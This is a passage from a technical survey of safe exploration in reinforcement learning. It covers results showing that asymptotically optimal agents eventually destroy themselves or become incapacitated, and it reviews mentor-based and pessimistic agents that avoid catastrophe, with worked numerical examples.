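Suppose that the probability of starting an expedition of length $m$ stayed above some $c > 0$ at infinitely many steps. By the definition of $\rho$, the expected gain at each of those steps would be above $c/\eta$, and the agent would complete the expedition with probability at least $c^m$. It would therefore expect to gain at least $c^{m+1}/\eta$ from each attempt, and infinitely much in total, which is impossible. The precise statement is

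$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_{t} \rho(h_{<t}, m, 0)^{m+1}\Big] \le \frac{m\,\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\mu)}.$$

With $\eta = 1$, an entropy of 10 and $w(\mu) = 0.01$, the bound is 1,000 for one-step expeditions, so their probability exceeds 0.1 at no more than 100,000 steps on average. For three-step expeditions, the same calculation with a threshold of 0.02 gives a limit of 19 billion steps. The bound holds for expeditions of every length, but it quickly becomes very large as they get longer.

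The probability of each expedition therefore tends to zero. The total probability also tends to zero, because expeditions of length $M$ or more never contribute more than $1/M$ to it, and only finitely many expeditions are shorter. Because even the most informative expedition of each length eventually yields almost no information, Inq's predictions must become accurate for every plan of that length.

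Accurate predictions over a fixed number of steps are enough if the agent's horizon is bounded. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the next 459 steps carry 99% of the discount weight. If Inq's predictions over those steps misjudge value by at most 0.01 and it explores with a probability of at most 0.0001 per step, the proof puts its value within 0.09 of the optimum. About half of that bound covers prediction errors and rewards beyond the 459 steps, and the rest covers the 4.5% chance that Inq explores during those steps. Both parts shrink to zero, so Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment.

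If the horizon grows, the agent has to predict ever further ahead, and its horizon may grow faster than its knowledge. Cohen and colleagues suspect that Inq then fails and, more tentatively, that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in this class.

This restriction also limits what the theorem implies about regret. Leike and colleagues need a recoverable environment to get from a vanishing gap to sublinear regret, and under a bounded horizon even communicating processes are usually not recoverable.

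### How randomness avoids the impossibility proof

Lattimore and Hutter wrote in their 2011 abstract that "no agent" can be strongly asymptotically optimal, but their proof covers only deterministic policies. The proof relies on a step $T$ after which the agent never makes a long run of bad moves, and adds a reward that the agent can reach only through such a run after $T$.

Suppose the run has length two, up gives a reward of 1/2, down gives 0, and $\gamma = 0.9$. A deterministic agent that plays down twice in a row loses 0.095 of value at the start of the run, so a strongly optimal one can do this only finitely often. But if an agent plays down at step $t$ with probability $1/\sqrt{t}$, independently of its other choices, two downs in a row have a probability of about $1/t$. These probabilities sum to infinity, so the agent makes infinitely many such runs with probability 1. Yet at step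 one million its value is only 0.0005 below the optimum, because it plays down with probability 0.001. Even after a first down, a second is still this unlikely, so there is no step $T$ for the construction to use.

Randomizing the step of the last run would not be enough. If there were some chance that the agent made its last run before step 1,000, it would fail with at least that probability in the environment where the reward becomes available at step 1,000. A strongly optimal agent must therefore almost surely keep making runs forever.

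Longer runs require far more exploration. If moves are independent, the probability of playing down could fall like $t^{-1/29}$ and still produce infinitely many runs of 29 downs. This probability is still 0.62 at step one million and doesn't reach 0.1 until step $10^{29}$. Strong asymptotic optimality is achievable, but the proof gives no reason to expect it in any realistic lifetime.

### Grid-world experiments

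Cohen and colleagues compared an approximation of Inq with BayesExp and Thompson sampling in square grids with walls and one dispenser, which gives reward with probability 0.75 per step when the agent stands on it. They averaged results over 50 simulations. On 10 × 10 grids the three agents performed about equally well. On 20 × 20 grids Inq matched BayesExp and did better than Thompson sampling. They attribute Thompson sampling's weaker performance to draws that place the dispenser too far away for the agent to plan a route, after which it moves at random. Inq and BayesExp, which seek information, always had an incentive to visit new cells.

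All the agents planned only six steps ahead, although the discount factor was 0.99. The first six steps carry less than 6% of the discount weight, so the experiment doesn't test the asymptotic guarantee. It does show that seeking information is a useful exploration strategy in a grid, though these grids contained no traps.

### The assumptions of the 2020 theorem

Asymptotic optimality ignores reward that is already out of reach, so an agent can destroy itself and still be asymptotically optimal. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat*, Cohen and colleagues asked whether an asymptotically optimal agent has to destroy itself.

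They need two definitions. A *context* is a set of finite histories that a computer program can recognize, such as those in which a certain machine is switched on. An *event* is a set of infinite histories, such as those in which the agent destroys itself at some point. An event $E$ is *accessible infinitely often* if there are a context, a computable deterministic policy $\pi^E$, a number of steps $k$ and a probability $\varepsilon > 0$ such that

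- the context occurs infinitely often, and
- whenever it occurs, following $\pi^E$ for $k$ steps causes $E$ with probability at least $\varepsilon$.

If a button is always present and each press has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, then the context contains every history, $\pi^E$ is "press the button", $k$ is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. An event *becomes inaccessible* if it is accessible only finitely often.

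They also make the *No Heaven Assumption*, which says that the agent's value in the true environment does not keep coming arbitrarily close to 1. The agent can still receive the highest reward at most steps. For example, an environment that gives reward 1 at 99 of every 100 steps and 0 at the remaining step satisfies the assumption, because with $\gamma = 0.99$ the value never exceeds 0.995. The assumption excludes agents that have nothing left to gain by exploring. If designers gave an agent nearly maximal reward forever and it recognized this, it could stop exploring, but they would in effect have frozen its policy. Cohen and colleagues add that the agents known at the time (BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq) keep trying everything even without this assumption.

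### Trying everything

The main step is the *Try Everything Lemma*. It applies to any computable deterministic policy, any context that occurs infinitely often and any number $m$. Under the No Heaven Assumption, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, follow that policy for $m$ steps from that context infinitely many times.

Suppose the agent receives 1/2 per step, has pressed the button seven times without benefit and will never press it again. Another environment behaves like the true one up to the eighth press, after which every reward is 1. It is computable, because a program only has to simulate the true environment and count presses. The agent has the same experiences in both environments, so it behaves the same way and keeps receiving 1/2 per step. But in the second environment, pressing the button once more would give it a value of 1. This gap of 1/2 remains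 at every later step, so the agent is not strongly optimal.

The same argument applies after any number of presses, with a different environment for each number. An agent that must succeed in all of these environments can never stop pressing. The No Heaven Assumption keeps the agent's value clearly below 1, so giving up on heaven means a non-negligible loss of value.

For sequences of several actions, Cohen and colleagues use induction. Suppose that the agent plays "down" infinitely often but plays it twice in a row only seven times. After the seventh time, whenever the agent plays "down", it is one action away from an eighth double. Some environment gives maximal reward forever after the eighth double, so the agent has a large gap each time it turns back. A strongly optimal agent can have such a gap only finitely often, so it must eventually complete the double. The same argument extends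 the result from two consecutive "down" actions to three, and so on.

### Every event happens or becomes inaccessible

Theorem 1 follows quickly. If the true environment satisfies the No Heaven Assumption and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 *every* event either happens or becomes inaccessible. As long as an event stays accessible, the agent keeps trying the policy that can cause it. In the case of the button, the probability that the agent survives $n$ presses is $0.99^n$, which tends to zero. The last two columns of this table show how long an agent would take, on average, to make that many presses at two rates of exploration, if nothing destroyed it first:

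| Presses | Chance of survival | Steps needed at rate $1/\sqrt{t}$ | Steps needed at rate $1/t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | about 2,600 | about $10^{43}$ |
| 500 | 0.7% | about 63,000 | about $10^{217}$ |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | about 250,000 | about $10^{434}$ |

At both rates the agent presses the button infinitely often, so it eventually destroys itself with probability 1. But at the rate $1/t$ it has an 87% chance of surviving the first million steps. The theorem gives no time by which the disaster must happen, and nobody has calculated one for Inq.

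An agent that explores even less can survive, but it is no longer optimal. If it presses with probability $1/t^2$ from step 2 on, it makes 0.64 presses on average over its lifetime and survives with probability above 99%. It also has a good chance of never pressing, and so of missing heaven if the first press leads there.

A warning does not protect a strongly optimal agent. Suppose the first press of a machine turns on a red light in 1% of cases, and a second press is fatal only while the light is on. A sensible agent would stop at the red light, but a strongly optimal agent keeps making first presses, so it sees the red light infinitely often, and by the lemma it must also press at a red light. In the first section's version of heaven and hell, an agent could rely on the letter it was shown because the letter was correct in both environments in the class. The class of all computable environments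 gives no such guarantee, because it includes some in which pressing at the next red light leads to heaven.

### Weakly optimal agents

Theorem 2 is the corresponding result for weak asymptotic optimality. An event is *regularly* accessible if the share of steps at which the context occurs stays above some positive number. With a weakly optimal agent, every event either happens or stops being regularly accessible. If the dangerous button appears only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the agent may leave it alone forever, because a gap at such rare steps doesn't affect the average.

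The published proof is sound for a single action, such as pressing the button, but has a gap when the event requires several steps in a row. Cohen and colleagues show that a weakly optimal agent cannot *regularly* be one step away from completing an untested sequence, and conclude that it can be in that position only finitely often. This doesn't follow, because the agent might be in that position infinitely often but more and more rarely.

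The theorem appears to fail in some of these cases. Suppose that up gives 1/2, down gives 0, $\gamma = 0.9$, and eight downs in a row destroy the agent. Consider an agent that explores shorter runs of downs but never plays eight in a row. At best, as far as it knows, the eighth down would lead to heaven. At the start of a run, that heaven is worth $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$, less than the 0.5 the agent gets from playing up. Going for heaven is worthwhile only partway through a run, and the agent can make those occasions so rare that they don't affect the average gap. The agent can thus be weakly optimal and never be destroyed, even though the disaster remains accessible at every step.

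The problem disappears if the effective horizon grows without limit, because eight steps without reward then lose almost nothing, so the agent has a substantial gap at every step where it could start the run. The single-action argument also extends to optimality in mean, and therefore to Thompson sampling. If the agent has some chance of stopping pressing a button that is always available, its *expected* gap cannot tend to zero in the environment where the next press leads to heaven.

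### Destroyed or incapacitated

The theorem allows an agent to avoid destroying itself if destruction becomes inaccessible. For example, the agent could permanently seal off the dangerous machine and stay safe. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "incapacitated". In a footnote, they accept that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which never had any means of destroying itself. But they argue that a person or an autopilot would have to lose a huge amount of capacity to lose every possible means of self-destruction. They give the example of psychiatric hospitals, which know that a pen gives a patient the capacity for self-destruction.

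A fence doesn't protect the agent if the agent can take it down, because taking it down and then pressing the button is one more sequence that the agent must try. The agent has to put the danger permanently out of its own reach, and in a world with many hazards, it would have to do so for all of them.

However, the definition of incapacitation also covers agents that have lost no ability. It requires a fixed minimum probability $\varepsilon$, so an event also becomes inaccessible if the risk per attempt keeps falling toward zero. Suppose the agent improves the machine after each press, and the $k$th press is fatal with probability $0.01/k^2$. The agent then has a 98% chance of surviving even if it presses forever, but it counts as incapacitated. So does an agent whose designers never put a hazard within its reach. Catt later summarized the result as showing that an asymptotically optimal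 agent will become incapacitated, "essentially it will die", which leaves out these harmless cases.

Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave destruction undefined. It could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that observations and rewards no longer depend on the agent's actions. Either definition has odd cases, such as an agent that arranges for a copy of itself to run on another machine before the original stops receiving rewards. They suggest that one could count a history as destruction if a particular person, shown the history, would almost certainly agree that it was. The theorem holds for every event, so the proof doesn't depend on which definition is used. The theorem therefore also applies to events that don't harm the agent but matter to others, such as the destruction of a building.

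### Smaller classes of environments

The theorem concerns agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. With more prior knowledge, an agent can stop exploring. For example, if it knows that the button leads to heaven by the tenth press or not at all, it can press ten times and then stop. It is then strongly optimal in each of these environments and has a 90% chance of survival. If it knows that the button never leads to heaven, it doesn't need to press at all.

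A small class of environments is not enough in itself to keep the agent safe, though. The class might contain only two environments, each a Markov decision process with three states. In both, a safe action gives a reward of 1/2, and pressing a button is fatal with probability 0.01. In the second, pressing the button also leads to heaven with probability 0.5. Otherwise, pressing it has no effect and gives no reward. If an agent had any chance of surviving in the first environment and giving up on the button after finitely many presses, the same run of presses without effect could also occur in the second. The agent would then have some chance of giving up there too and missing heaven forever. To be strongly optimal in both environments, it must therefore keep pressing the button in the first for as long as it survives, so it destroys itself there with probability 1.

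This follows from the requirement that the agent succeed with probability *exactly* 1. An agent that stops after ten fruitless presses has only a 0.08% chance of failing the criterion in the second environment. It misses heaven in about 2% of runs, but in most of these a press has destroyed it first, which the criterion doesn't count as a failure. In the first environment, it has a 90% chance of survival instead of none. Allowing a small chance of failure removes the certainty of destruction in this example. It isn't as simple in the class of all computable environments, because no number of failed presses makes heaven on the next press improbable under every prior.

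Cohen and colleagues justify the large class by pointing out that the real world is not a fully observable process with finitely many states. If their result held only for such processes, one could hope that the difficulty would disappear as AI advances. They compare that kind of difficulty to self-driving car crashes and argue that the problem of safe exploration is more fundamental. This is a reasonable argument for using the large class, but it doesn't show that an agent for such a world has to be asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues themselves defend AIXI for giving up exploration.

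### Comparison with the older result on regret

Researchers already knew that agents designed for sublinear regret in ergodic Markov decision processes fall into traps if there are any. The designers assumed that no traps exist, so the agents explore as if every mistake could be undone. One could hope to solve the problem by dropping that assumption and seeking a weaker guarantee.

Asymptotic optimality is a weaker requirement in this respect, because it compares the agent's performance only with what is still achievable from its current situation. Cohen and colleagues consider their result more substantial because even this weaker goal dooms the agent.

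Theorem 1 also applies to an agent that knows about the danger. Its prior may include every kind of trap, and after a few near misses it may be almost certain that the button can only harm it. It must still press the button again, because it has to succeed even in environments to which it assigns a tiny posterior weight.

The heaven-and-hell argument shows that every policy has linear regret in at least one of two environments, but the agent may be lucky enough to be in the other. The 2020 theorem applies to whichever environment the agent is in, provided that environment contains no heaven. Luck can delay disaster, but a strongly asymptotically optimal agent cannot avoid it forever if the danger remains accessible.

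## 2017 to 2020: leaving exploration to a mentor

An agent that has to test everything itself will eventually test whatever can destroy it. To avoid this, it can test only actions it can undo, or leave the tests to a mentor who knows the dangers. The first approach needs no mentor, but the agent needs prior knowledge to tell which actions it can undo.

### Exploring only where there is a way back

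Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, compare safe exploration to skiing, where a careful skier stays out of a valley that has no lift. Their agent explores a Markov decision process whose transition probabilities $P$ it does not know, and it starts with a belief, a probability distribution over the possible values of $P$. It leaves its home state $s_0$ under an exploration policy $\pi_o$. At a random recall time it switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. The exploration policy is *$\delta$-safe* if there is a return policy for which

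$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\Pr(\text{the agent gets back to } s_0 \mid P, \pi_o, \pi_r)\big] \ge \delta.$$

Among the $\delta$-safe policies, the agent chooses the one that promises the most exploration.

The return policy must be the same for every $P$ in the average. Suppose the agent knows that one of two paths leads home and the other is a dead end, but not which is which. A way back certainly exists, but the agent has only a 50% chance of taking it. Averaging the transition probabilities first would also be a mistake. Suppose a slope is either always climbable or never climbable, with equal probability. Under the averaged process, each attempt succeeds half the time, so an agent that keeps trying eventually climbs it with probability 1, although the true probability is only 50%.

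Deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient general method. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore impose a stricter condition that is easier to compute. In one of their grid examples, this condition treats a 20% chance of getting stuck as 40%.

They tested the method on a simulated rover in a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater and be unable to leave. They measured how much uncertainty about the terrain it removed in 15,000 steps:

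| Safety level $\delta$ | Reduction in entropy of the height map |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No constraint | 3,214 |

The unconstrained rover explored least because it soon got stuck in a crater. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) reports a similar result for a smaller area at the same coordinates. When the rover did not make sure it could return, it soon reached a spot with no safe path to its next target, while the full method explored over 80% of the area the rover could safely reach.

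These rovers succeed because they learn about places before they enter them. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover starts with height data from orbit and measures the surrounding terrain from a distance. Without such information, the method can't tell which actions are safe. In a variant of the heaven-and-hell pair, one action keeps the agent in a good state and the other sends it to hell for good, and the two versions differ in which action does which. If the agent gives both versions equal weight, either action has a 50% chance of ruling out a return, so a high safety level forbids both. If it gives a weight of 0.99 to the wrong version, it goes to hell even at a safety level of 0.98.

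The safety level also doesn't cover an agent's whole lifetime, because the published algorithm plans again after every step and treats the current state as its new home. If each of 100 successive plans carried an independent 2% risk of no return, the agent would have only a 13% chance of avoiding that outcome every time.

Such an agent gives up any improvement it cannot reverse. In a room where the reward is 0.3 per step, it will not go through a one-way door to a room where the reward is 1, even if it knows exactly what is behind the door.

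### A mentor who is merely sane

A person who can do a task safely already has the knowledge the agent lacks, but may be unable to write it down as a probability distribution. Vanessa Kosoy's solution, *delegative reinforcement learning*, lets the agent delegate individual decisions to such a person, called the mentor. When the agent delegates, the mentor chooses the action, and the agent sees both the action and its result.

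Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, weakened a demanding assumption from an earlier post, in which the mentor had to be more likely to choose the optimal action than any other. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, states the new assumption as follows. Let $Q^0(s,a)$ be the highest long-run value still achievable after action $a$ in state $s$, meaning the limit of the optimal value as the discount factor tends to 1. A mentor is *$\epsilon$-sane* if, in every state,

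- every action it might take has the highest $Q^0$ available there, and
- it takes some optimal action with probability greater than $\epsilon$.

"Optimal" here means optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. The first condition allows mistakes that lose reward for a while, even for 1,000 steps, but rules out permanent losses. A mentor who goes through a one-way door into a worse room with probability one in a billion is not sane. The mentor may still take unavoidable risks. If every action in some state has at least a 1% chance of leading to hell and the outcomes are otherwise equal, the mentor may take an action whose chance is exactly 1%.

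The second condition can be very weak. In a bandit, where no action does lasting damage, a mentor who chooses among four arms at random is $\epsilon$-sane for any $\epsilon$ below 1/4. Always delegating to this mentor would be safe but would give linear regret, so the agent has to learn to do better than the mentor.

### When the agent delegates

The agent starts with $N$ equally likely hypotheses. Each one specifies both the transition probabilities and the mentor's policy, and the mentor it describes is $\epsilon$-sane in the process it describes. The algorithm is a form of Thompson sampling with a safety check:

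1. Every $T$ steps, the agent draws a hypothesis from its current belief.
2. At each step, it looks up an action that is optimal under that hypothesis and that the hypothetical mentor takes with probability above $\epsilon$.
3. If every remaining hypothesis gives the mentor a positive probability of taking this action in the current state, the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
4. It updates its belief on the new state and, if it delegated, on the mentor's choice.
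5. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold $\eta$.

If the agent discards the hypothesis it is following, it spends the rest of the period taking any action that passes the check in step 3, and delegates when no action passes.

In the variant of heaven and hell with a third action, "wait", that is harmless but pays nothing, a mentor might take the right action 10% of the time and wait otherwise. Whichever hypothesis the agent draws, under the other one the mentor would never take the recommended action, so the agent delegates. It learns nothing when the mentor waits. The first time the mentor takes $a$, the agent rules out the hypothesis that $a$ leads to hell, and from then on it takes $a$ by itself. On average, this takes ten delegations and loses nine units of reward. The agent then earns 1 per step, compared with the mentor's average of 0.1.

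Kosoy's agent does not need to have watched the mentor in every state, because an observation in one state can rule out a hypothesis and thereby clear actions in many others. Cohen and colleagues describe a stricter rule, in which the agent takes an action only if it has seen the mentor take that action from the same state.

As long as the true hypothesis survives, the agent takes only actions that the real mentor might have taken, so its actions do not destroy long-run value. The probability of discarding the true hypothesis is at most $\eta(N-1)$. Delegations are limited because the agent's initial uncertainty is only $\ln N$ and each delegation is expected to yield information of at least order $\eta\epsilon$. With $N = 10$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the chance of discarding the true hypothesis is at most 9%. If the agent never discards it, Kosoy's bound is about 6,060 delegations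 on average, however long the agent runs.

### The regret bound and its price

Kosoy measures discounted regret, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, against the optimal policy run from the start. Averaged over the hypotheses, it is at most

$$C\left(\eta N + \frac{\bar t}{T} + \sqrt{\frac{(1-\gamma)T\ln N}{\eta}} + \frac{(1-\gamma)T\ln N}{\eta^2}\Big(\frac{1}{\epsilon}+|A|\Big)\right),$$

where $C$ is a constant and $|A|$ is the number of actions. The first term covers the risk of discarding the truth. In the second, $\bar t$ is roughly the reward that a reparable mistake can lose, so this term covers temporary losses carried over from one period to the next. The third is the price of learning by Thompson sampling, and the last is the price of delegating. A higher threshold $\eta$ means fewer delegations but a greater risk of discarding the truth.

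If $\eta$ shrinks like $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ and $T$ grows like $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$, the regret under each hypothesis is at most

$$C\left(N^6 \ln N \Big(\frac{1}{\epsilon}+|A|\Big)(\bar t+1)\right)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}.$$

An agent with discount factor $\gamma$ plans over roughly $n = 1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Its total regret is therefore of order $n^{3/4}$, which is sublinear, and the number of delegations is of order $n^{1/4}$. If $n$ increases from ten thousand to a hundred million, the regret per step falls by a factor of ten.

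The constants are large. For 10 hypotheses, 4 actions, $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\bar t = 9$ and $C = 1$, the bound is vacuous (at least 1) until $n$ exceeds about 320 million steps. With 20 hypotheses, it takes 83 times as many steps. Kosoy derives the guarantee for each hypothesis from the average, which adds a factor of $N$, and expects that other kinds of bound are possible.

The theorem has several other limits. It covers only finitely many hypotheses, states and actions. All the hypotheses share one reward function, so the agent knows the reward of each state. The designer must also fix $\eta$ and $T$ for a given discount factor, so the same agent does not automatically improve if it has to plan further ahead. The 2017 post extends learnability to countably many hypotheses, but gives no rate.

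That post also allows for *corrupt* states, in which neither the mentor nor the reward signal is still reliable. The bound still holds if the mentor never leads the agent from an uncorrupted state into a corrupt one and the agent can do well enough without entering any. Kosoy called this unrealistic for humans, because it assumes a mentor who can already avoid every catastrophe. The model therefore can't describe an AI meant to prevent catastrophes that people can't prevent.

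### Cohen's objection

In a comment on Kosoy's post, Michael Cohen argued that the result seemed to apply only to ergodic processes. He pointed to a line in a proof that assumes, without loss of generality, that the agent can reach every state from the starting state. He noted that if the agent discards the unreachable states, it might be left with just one state.

The objection is wrong because an agent may be able to reach a state but not leave it. In the variant of heaven and hell, the agent can reach hell from the start, so hell stays in the model, and it is a trap because no action leads out. The line removes only states the agent could never have entered. It is also from the part on corrupt states, not the proof of the main regret bound.

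The objection also fails against the 2019 theorem, which does not assume anything about reachability. In a communicating process, which Cohen calls ergodic, the first condition on the mentor would be trivially satisfied, because no action could lower the long-run value. Cohen later described the setting as non-ergodic in his 2020 paper with Hutter.

### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues wanted a guarantee for environments without a finite list of states. Their 2020 paper on the dangers of asymptotic optimality also introduces an agent called Mentee. It has one prior over all computable environments and another over a countable set of possible mentor policies, both with finite entropy. When it acts for itself, it takes the Bayes-optimal action. It never explores by itself, but defers to the mentor with probability

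$$\sum_{m \ge 1}\;\sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Big\{1,\; \frac{\eta}{m} V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}\Big\}.$$

Here $V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}$ is the information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from $m$ steps under the mentor's control, and $\eta$ is now an exploration constant. The rule resembles that of the strongly optimal agent Inq, except that the mentor chooses the exploratory actions and Mentee also counts what it would learn about the mentor's policy. If $\eta = 0.1$ and there is never more than 1 bit left to learn, Mentee defers with probability at most 6.4%.

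Cohen and colleagues prove two results for agents with a bounded effective horizon. With probability 1, the probability of deferring tends to zero, and Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's:

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\; \big[V^{\text{Mentee}}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\text{mentor}}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\big] \ge 0.$$

Mentee's rate of deferral tends to zero for the same reason as Inq's exploration, and its predictions become accurate for both its own policy and the mentor's. Mentee always chooses the policy with the highest estimated value, and the mentor's policy is one of the options. So if both value estimates are within 0.01 of the true values, the value of Mentee's policy is at most 0.02 below that of the mentor's.

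The guarantee compares Mentee with the mentor starting from the history Mentee has produced, which leaves the same loophole as asymptotic optimality. If Mentee is in hell, it still matches the mentor, whose policy is worth nothing there either. Cohen and colleagues admit that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and that poor generalization might lead it to destruction while it exploits.

For example, suppose Mentee receives 0.4 per step and its prior gives a button an even chance of leading to heaven or to hell. The mentor knows that the button leads to hell and never presses it. Mentee can watch for 1,000 steps and learn that the mentor avoids the button, but it concludes nothing about where the button leads, because its beliefs about the mentor and the environment are independent. When it next acts for itself, pressing has an expected value of 0.5, so it presses. Kosoy's agent would treat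 the mentor's behaviour as evidence about the button, because each of its hypotheses ties a mentor to an environment.

### A grid with traps

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid. Reward dispensers were at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 per step. Each cell held a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that entered a trap received −30 at every step from then on. One step in a trap therefore cancelled the average reward from 40 steps at a dispenser. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

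Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and the mentor. The three other learners explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps (± 2.5 percentage points). The rate of deferral fell slowly, and when Mentee deferred, the mentor sometimes led it away from a dispenser it had already found.

The published results come from a single random seed, although Cohen and colleagues report similar results from several others. The comparison is also uneven, since only Mentee could consult someone who knew where the traps were. The results therefore show the value of that knowledge more than the quality of the deferral rule.

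The experiment also did little to test Mentee's admitted weakness. All the learners started out believing that each cell was equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. With that prior, an agent that maximizes expected reward has good reason to avoid any cell it knows nothing about, because a trap loses much more reward than a dispenser can give. The button example, in which the prior makes a fatal action look attractive, would be a harder test.

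### Planning for the worst plausible environment

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address this weakness by changing how the agent acts when it is on its own. Their agent considers a countable class of environments and a countable class of mentor policies, and its designers choose a level of pessimism $\beta$ between 0 and 1. At each step, it does the following:

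1. It ranks the environments by posterior weight and keeps the top ones until their total weight exceeds $\beta$.
2. For every policy, it finds the lowest value among these environments. It selects the policy for which this lowest value, $Y$, is highest.
3. It draws one environment and one mentor policy from its posteriors and calculates the value $X$ of that policy in that environment.
4. It draws a positive random number $Z$, for example uniformly between 0 and 2. If $X > Y + Z$, or if $Y = 0$, it defers to the mentor. Otherwise it follows the policy selected in step 2.

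In the button example, an agent with $\beta = 0.95$ considers both environments. Pressing is worth 0 in the worse one and not pressing is worth 0.4 in both, so it never presses. If it draws an environment and a mentor policy that together give a value of 0.7, it defers to the mentor with a probability of 15%. The level of pessimism matters, because if the prior had given heaven a weight of 0.97, the same agent would have ignored the fatal environment and pressed.

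Like Mentee, this agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the history the agent has reached, and its probability of deferring tends to zero. Both results hold with probability 1 for any fixed discount factor below 1. The proof requires that the rewards the agent actually receives, even in a trap, never fall below some positive number, although the agent must consider a reward of 0 possible.

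### Respecting precedent

The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. An event $E$ can be any set of histories, each ending in the action that brings the event about. The class of environments must include one, $\mu_E$, that behaves identically to the true environment $\mu$ until $E$ happens and gives reward 0 forever afterwards. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every environment that a program can compute within certain limits on time and memory. The theorem then covers any event that a program can check within related limits.

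With probability at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)},$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by its own action, over its whole lifetime. (Cohen and Hutter write the denominator as $c_E\,w(\mu)$, which is the same number.) If the twin has a prior weight of one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta = 1 - 10^{-8}$.

In the proof, the true environment and its twin make the same predictions until $E$ happens, so the ratio of their weights stays constant until then. The probability that the true environment's weight ever falls to 1% of its prior value is at most 1%. As long as the weight stays above that level and $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the twin remains among the environments that the agent considers, and any policy that causes $E$ at once has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore chooses another policy, or defers to the mentor if every other policy also has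 a worst-case value of 0.

Leike and Hutter used the same device in their dogmatic prior, where an imagined hell stopped a Bayes-optimal agent from leaving a bad policy. Here an imagined hell is useful because the mentor can still take the steps the agent avoids, and the agent learns from the results.

The designers don't have to describe the catastrophe or recognize it when it happens. They only have to make the agent pessimistic enough, but they can't calculate how pessimistic without a rough estimate of the twin's weight. Less pessimism is needed if the mentor acts alone at first. If that period raises the weight of the true environment from 0.001 to nearly 1 and $E$ does not happen, the twin's weight also rises a thousandfold, and $\beta = 1 - 10^{-5}$ is enough in the example.

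The theorem applies equally to good and bad events. If an explosion and a cure in a laboratory both have twins with enough weight, the agent won't cause either one unless the mentor has already done so. This limitation seems reasonable where a failure would be disastrous, but it rules out much of what people might want a capable agent to do.

The agent can still outperform the mentor by doing familiar things more often. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between "heads", which pays 1, and "tails", which pays 1/2. At any level of pessimism, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. Cohen and Hutter conclude that an observer looking for a bias would become 99% certain of it with probability 1, but would rarely do so when watching the mentor alone.

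The observer's certainty is itself an unprecedented event, so a very pessimistic agent should almost never be the one to cause it. The two results are compatible only if the mentor usually makes the choice that completes the evidence. The theorem therefore does not rule out that the agent prepares an event and the mentor then causes it with an ordinary action. Trusting the mentor's habits may not be enough if the agent has changed the situation in which the mentor acts.

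### The optimal policy or the mentor as benchmark

| | Delegative agent | Mentee | Pessimistic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Optimal policy, from the start | Mentor, from the current history | Mentor, from the current history |
| Environments | Finite Markov decision processes, finitely many hypotheses | All computable environments | Any countable class; a rich one for the safety theorem |
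| Mentor's skill | Must sometimes act optimally in every state | Any | Any |
| Mentor's safety | Must never lower long-run value | Needed only for safe exploration | Needed only to exclude the event altogether |
| Speed of learning | Explicit bound | None given | None given |

With the mentor who takes the right action 10% of the time and otherwise waits, Kosoy's theorem guarantees an average reward close to 1 if the agent plans far enough ahead. The results of Cohen and colleagues and of Cohen and Hutter guarantee only that the agent will do no worse than the mentor, whose average reward is 0.1. But these two results still hold if the mentor never takes the best action in some state, while Kosoy's theorem no longer applies.

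None of the three agents relies on the mentor to recognize danger. Cohen and colleagues accept that an overseer who can spot and block risky actions is better where one exists, because this interferes less with an otherwise successful agent. However, a person may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is too complicated or unfamiliar to think of. That person would be a safe mentor but, as an overseer, might not notice an agent beginning the sequence and so would let it continue.

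Cohen and colleagues leave open whether general environments allow any guarantee that is stronger than matching a benchmark and does not doom the agent. Cohen and Hutter add that they know of no finite-time performance bounds for agents in such environments, except bounds on the agent's errors in predicting the consequences of its own policy.

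## 2024 to 2026: regret bounds when some errors are permanent

Mentee, the pessimistic agent and Kosoy's delegative agent all rely on Bayesian inference, which is intractable in most rich environments. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues replaced the prior with a measure of how similar two situations are. Their first result covers an agent whose only goal is to avoid catastrophe, and they later extended it to agents that must also earn reward.

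### A product instead of a sum

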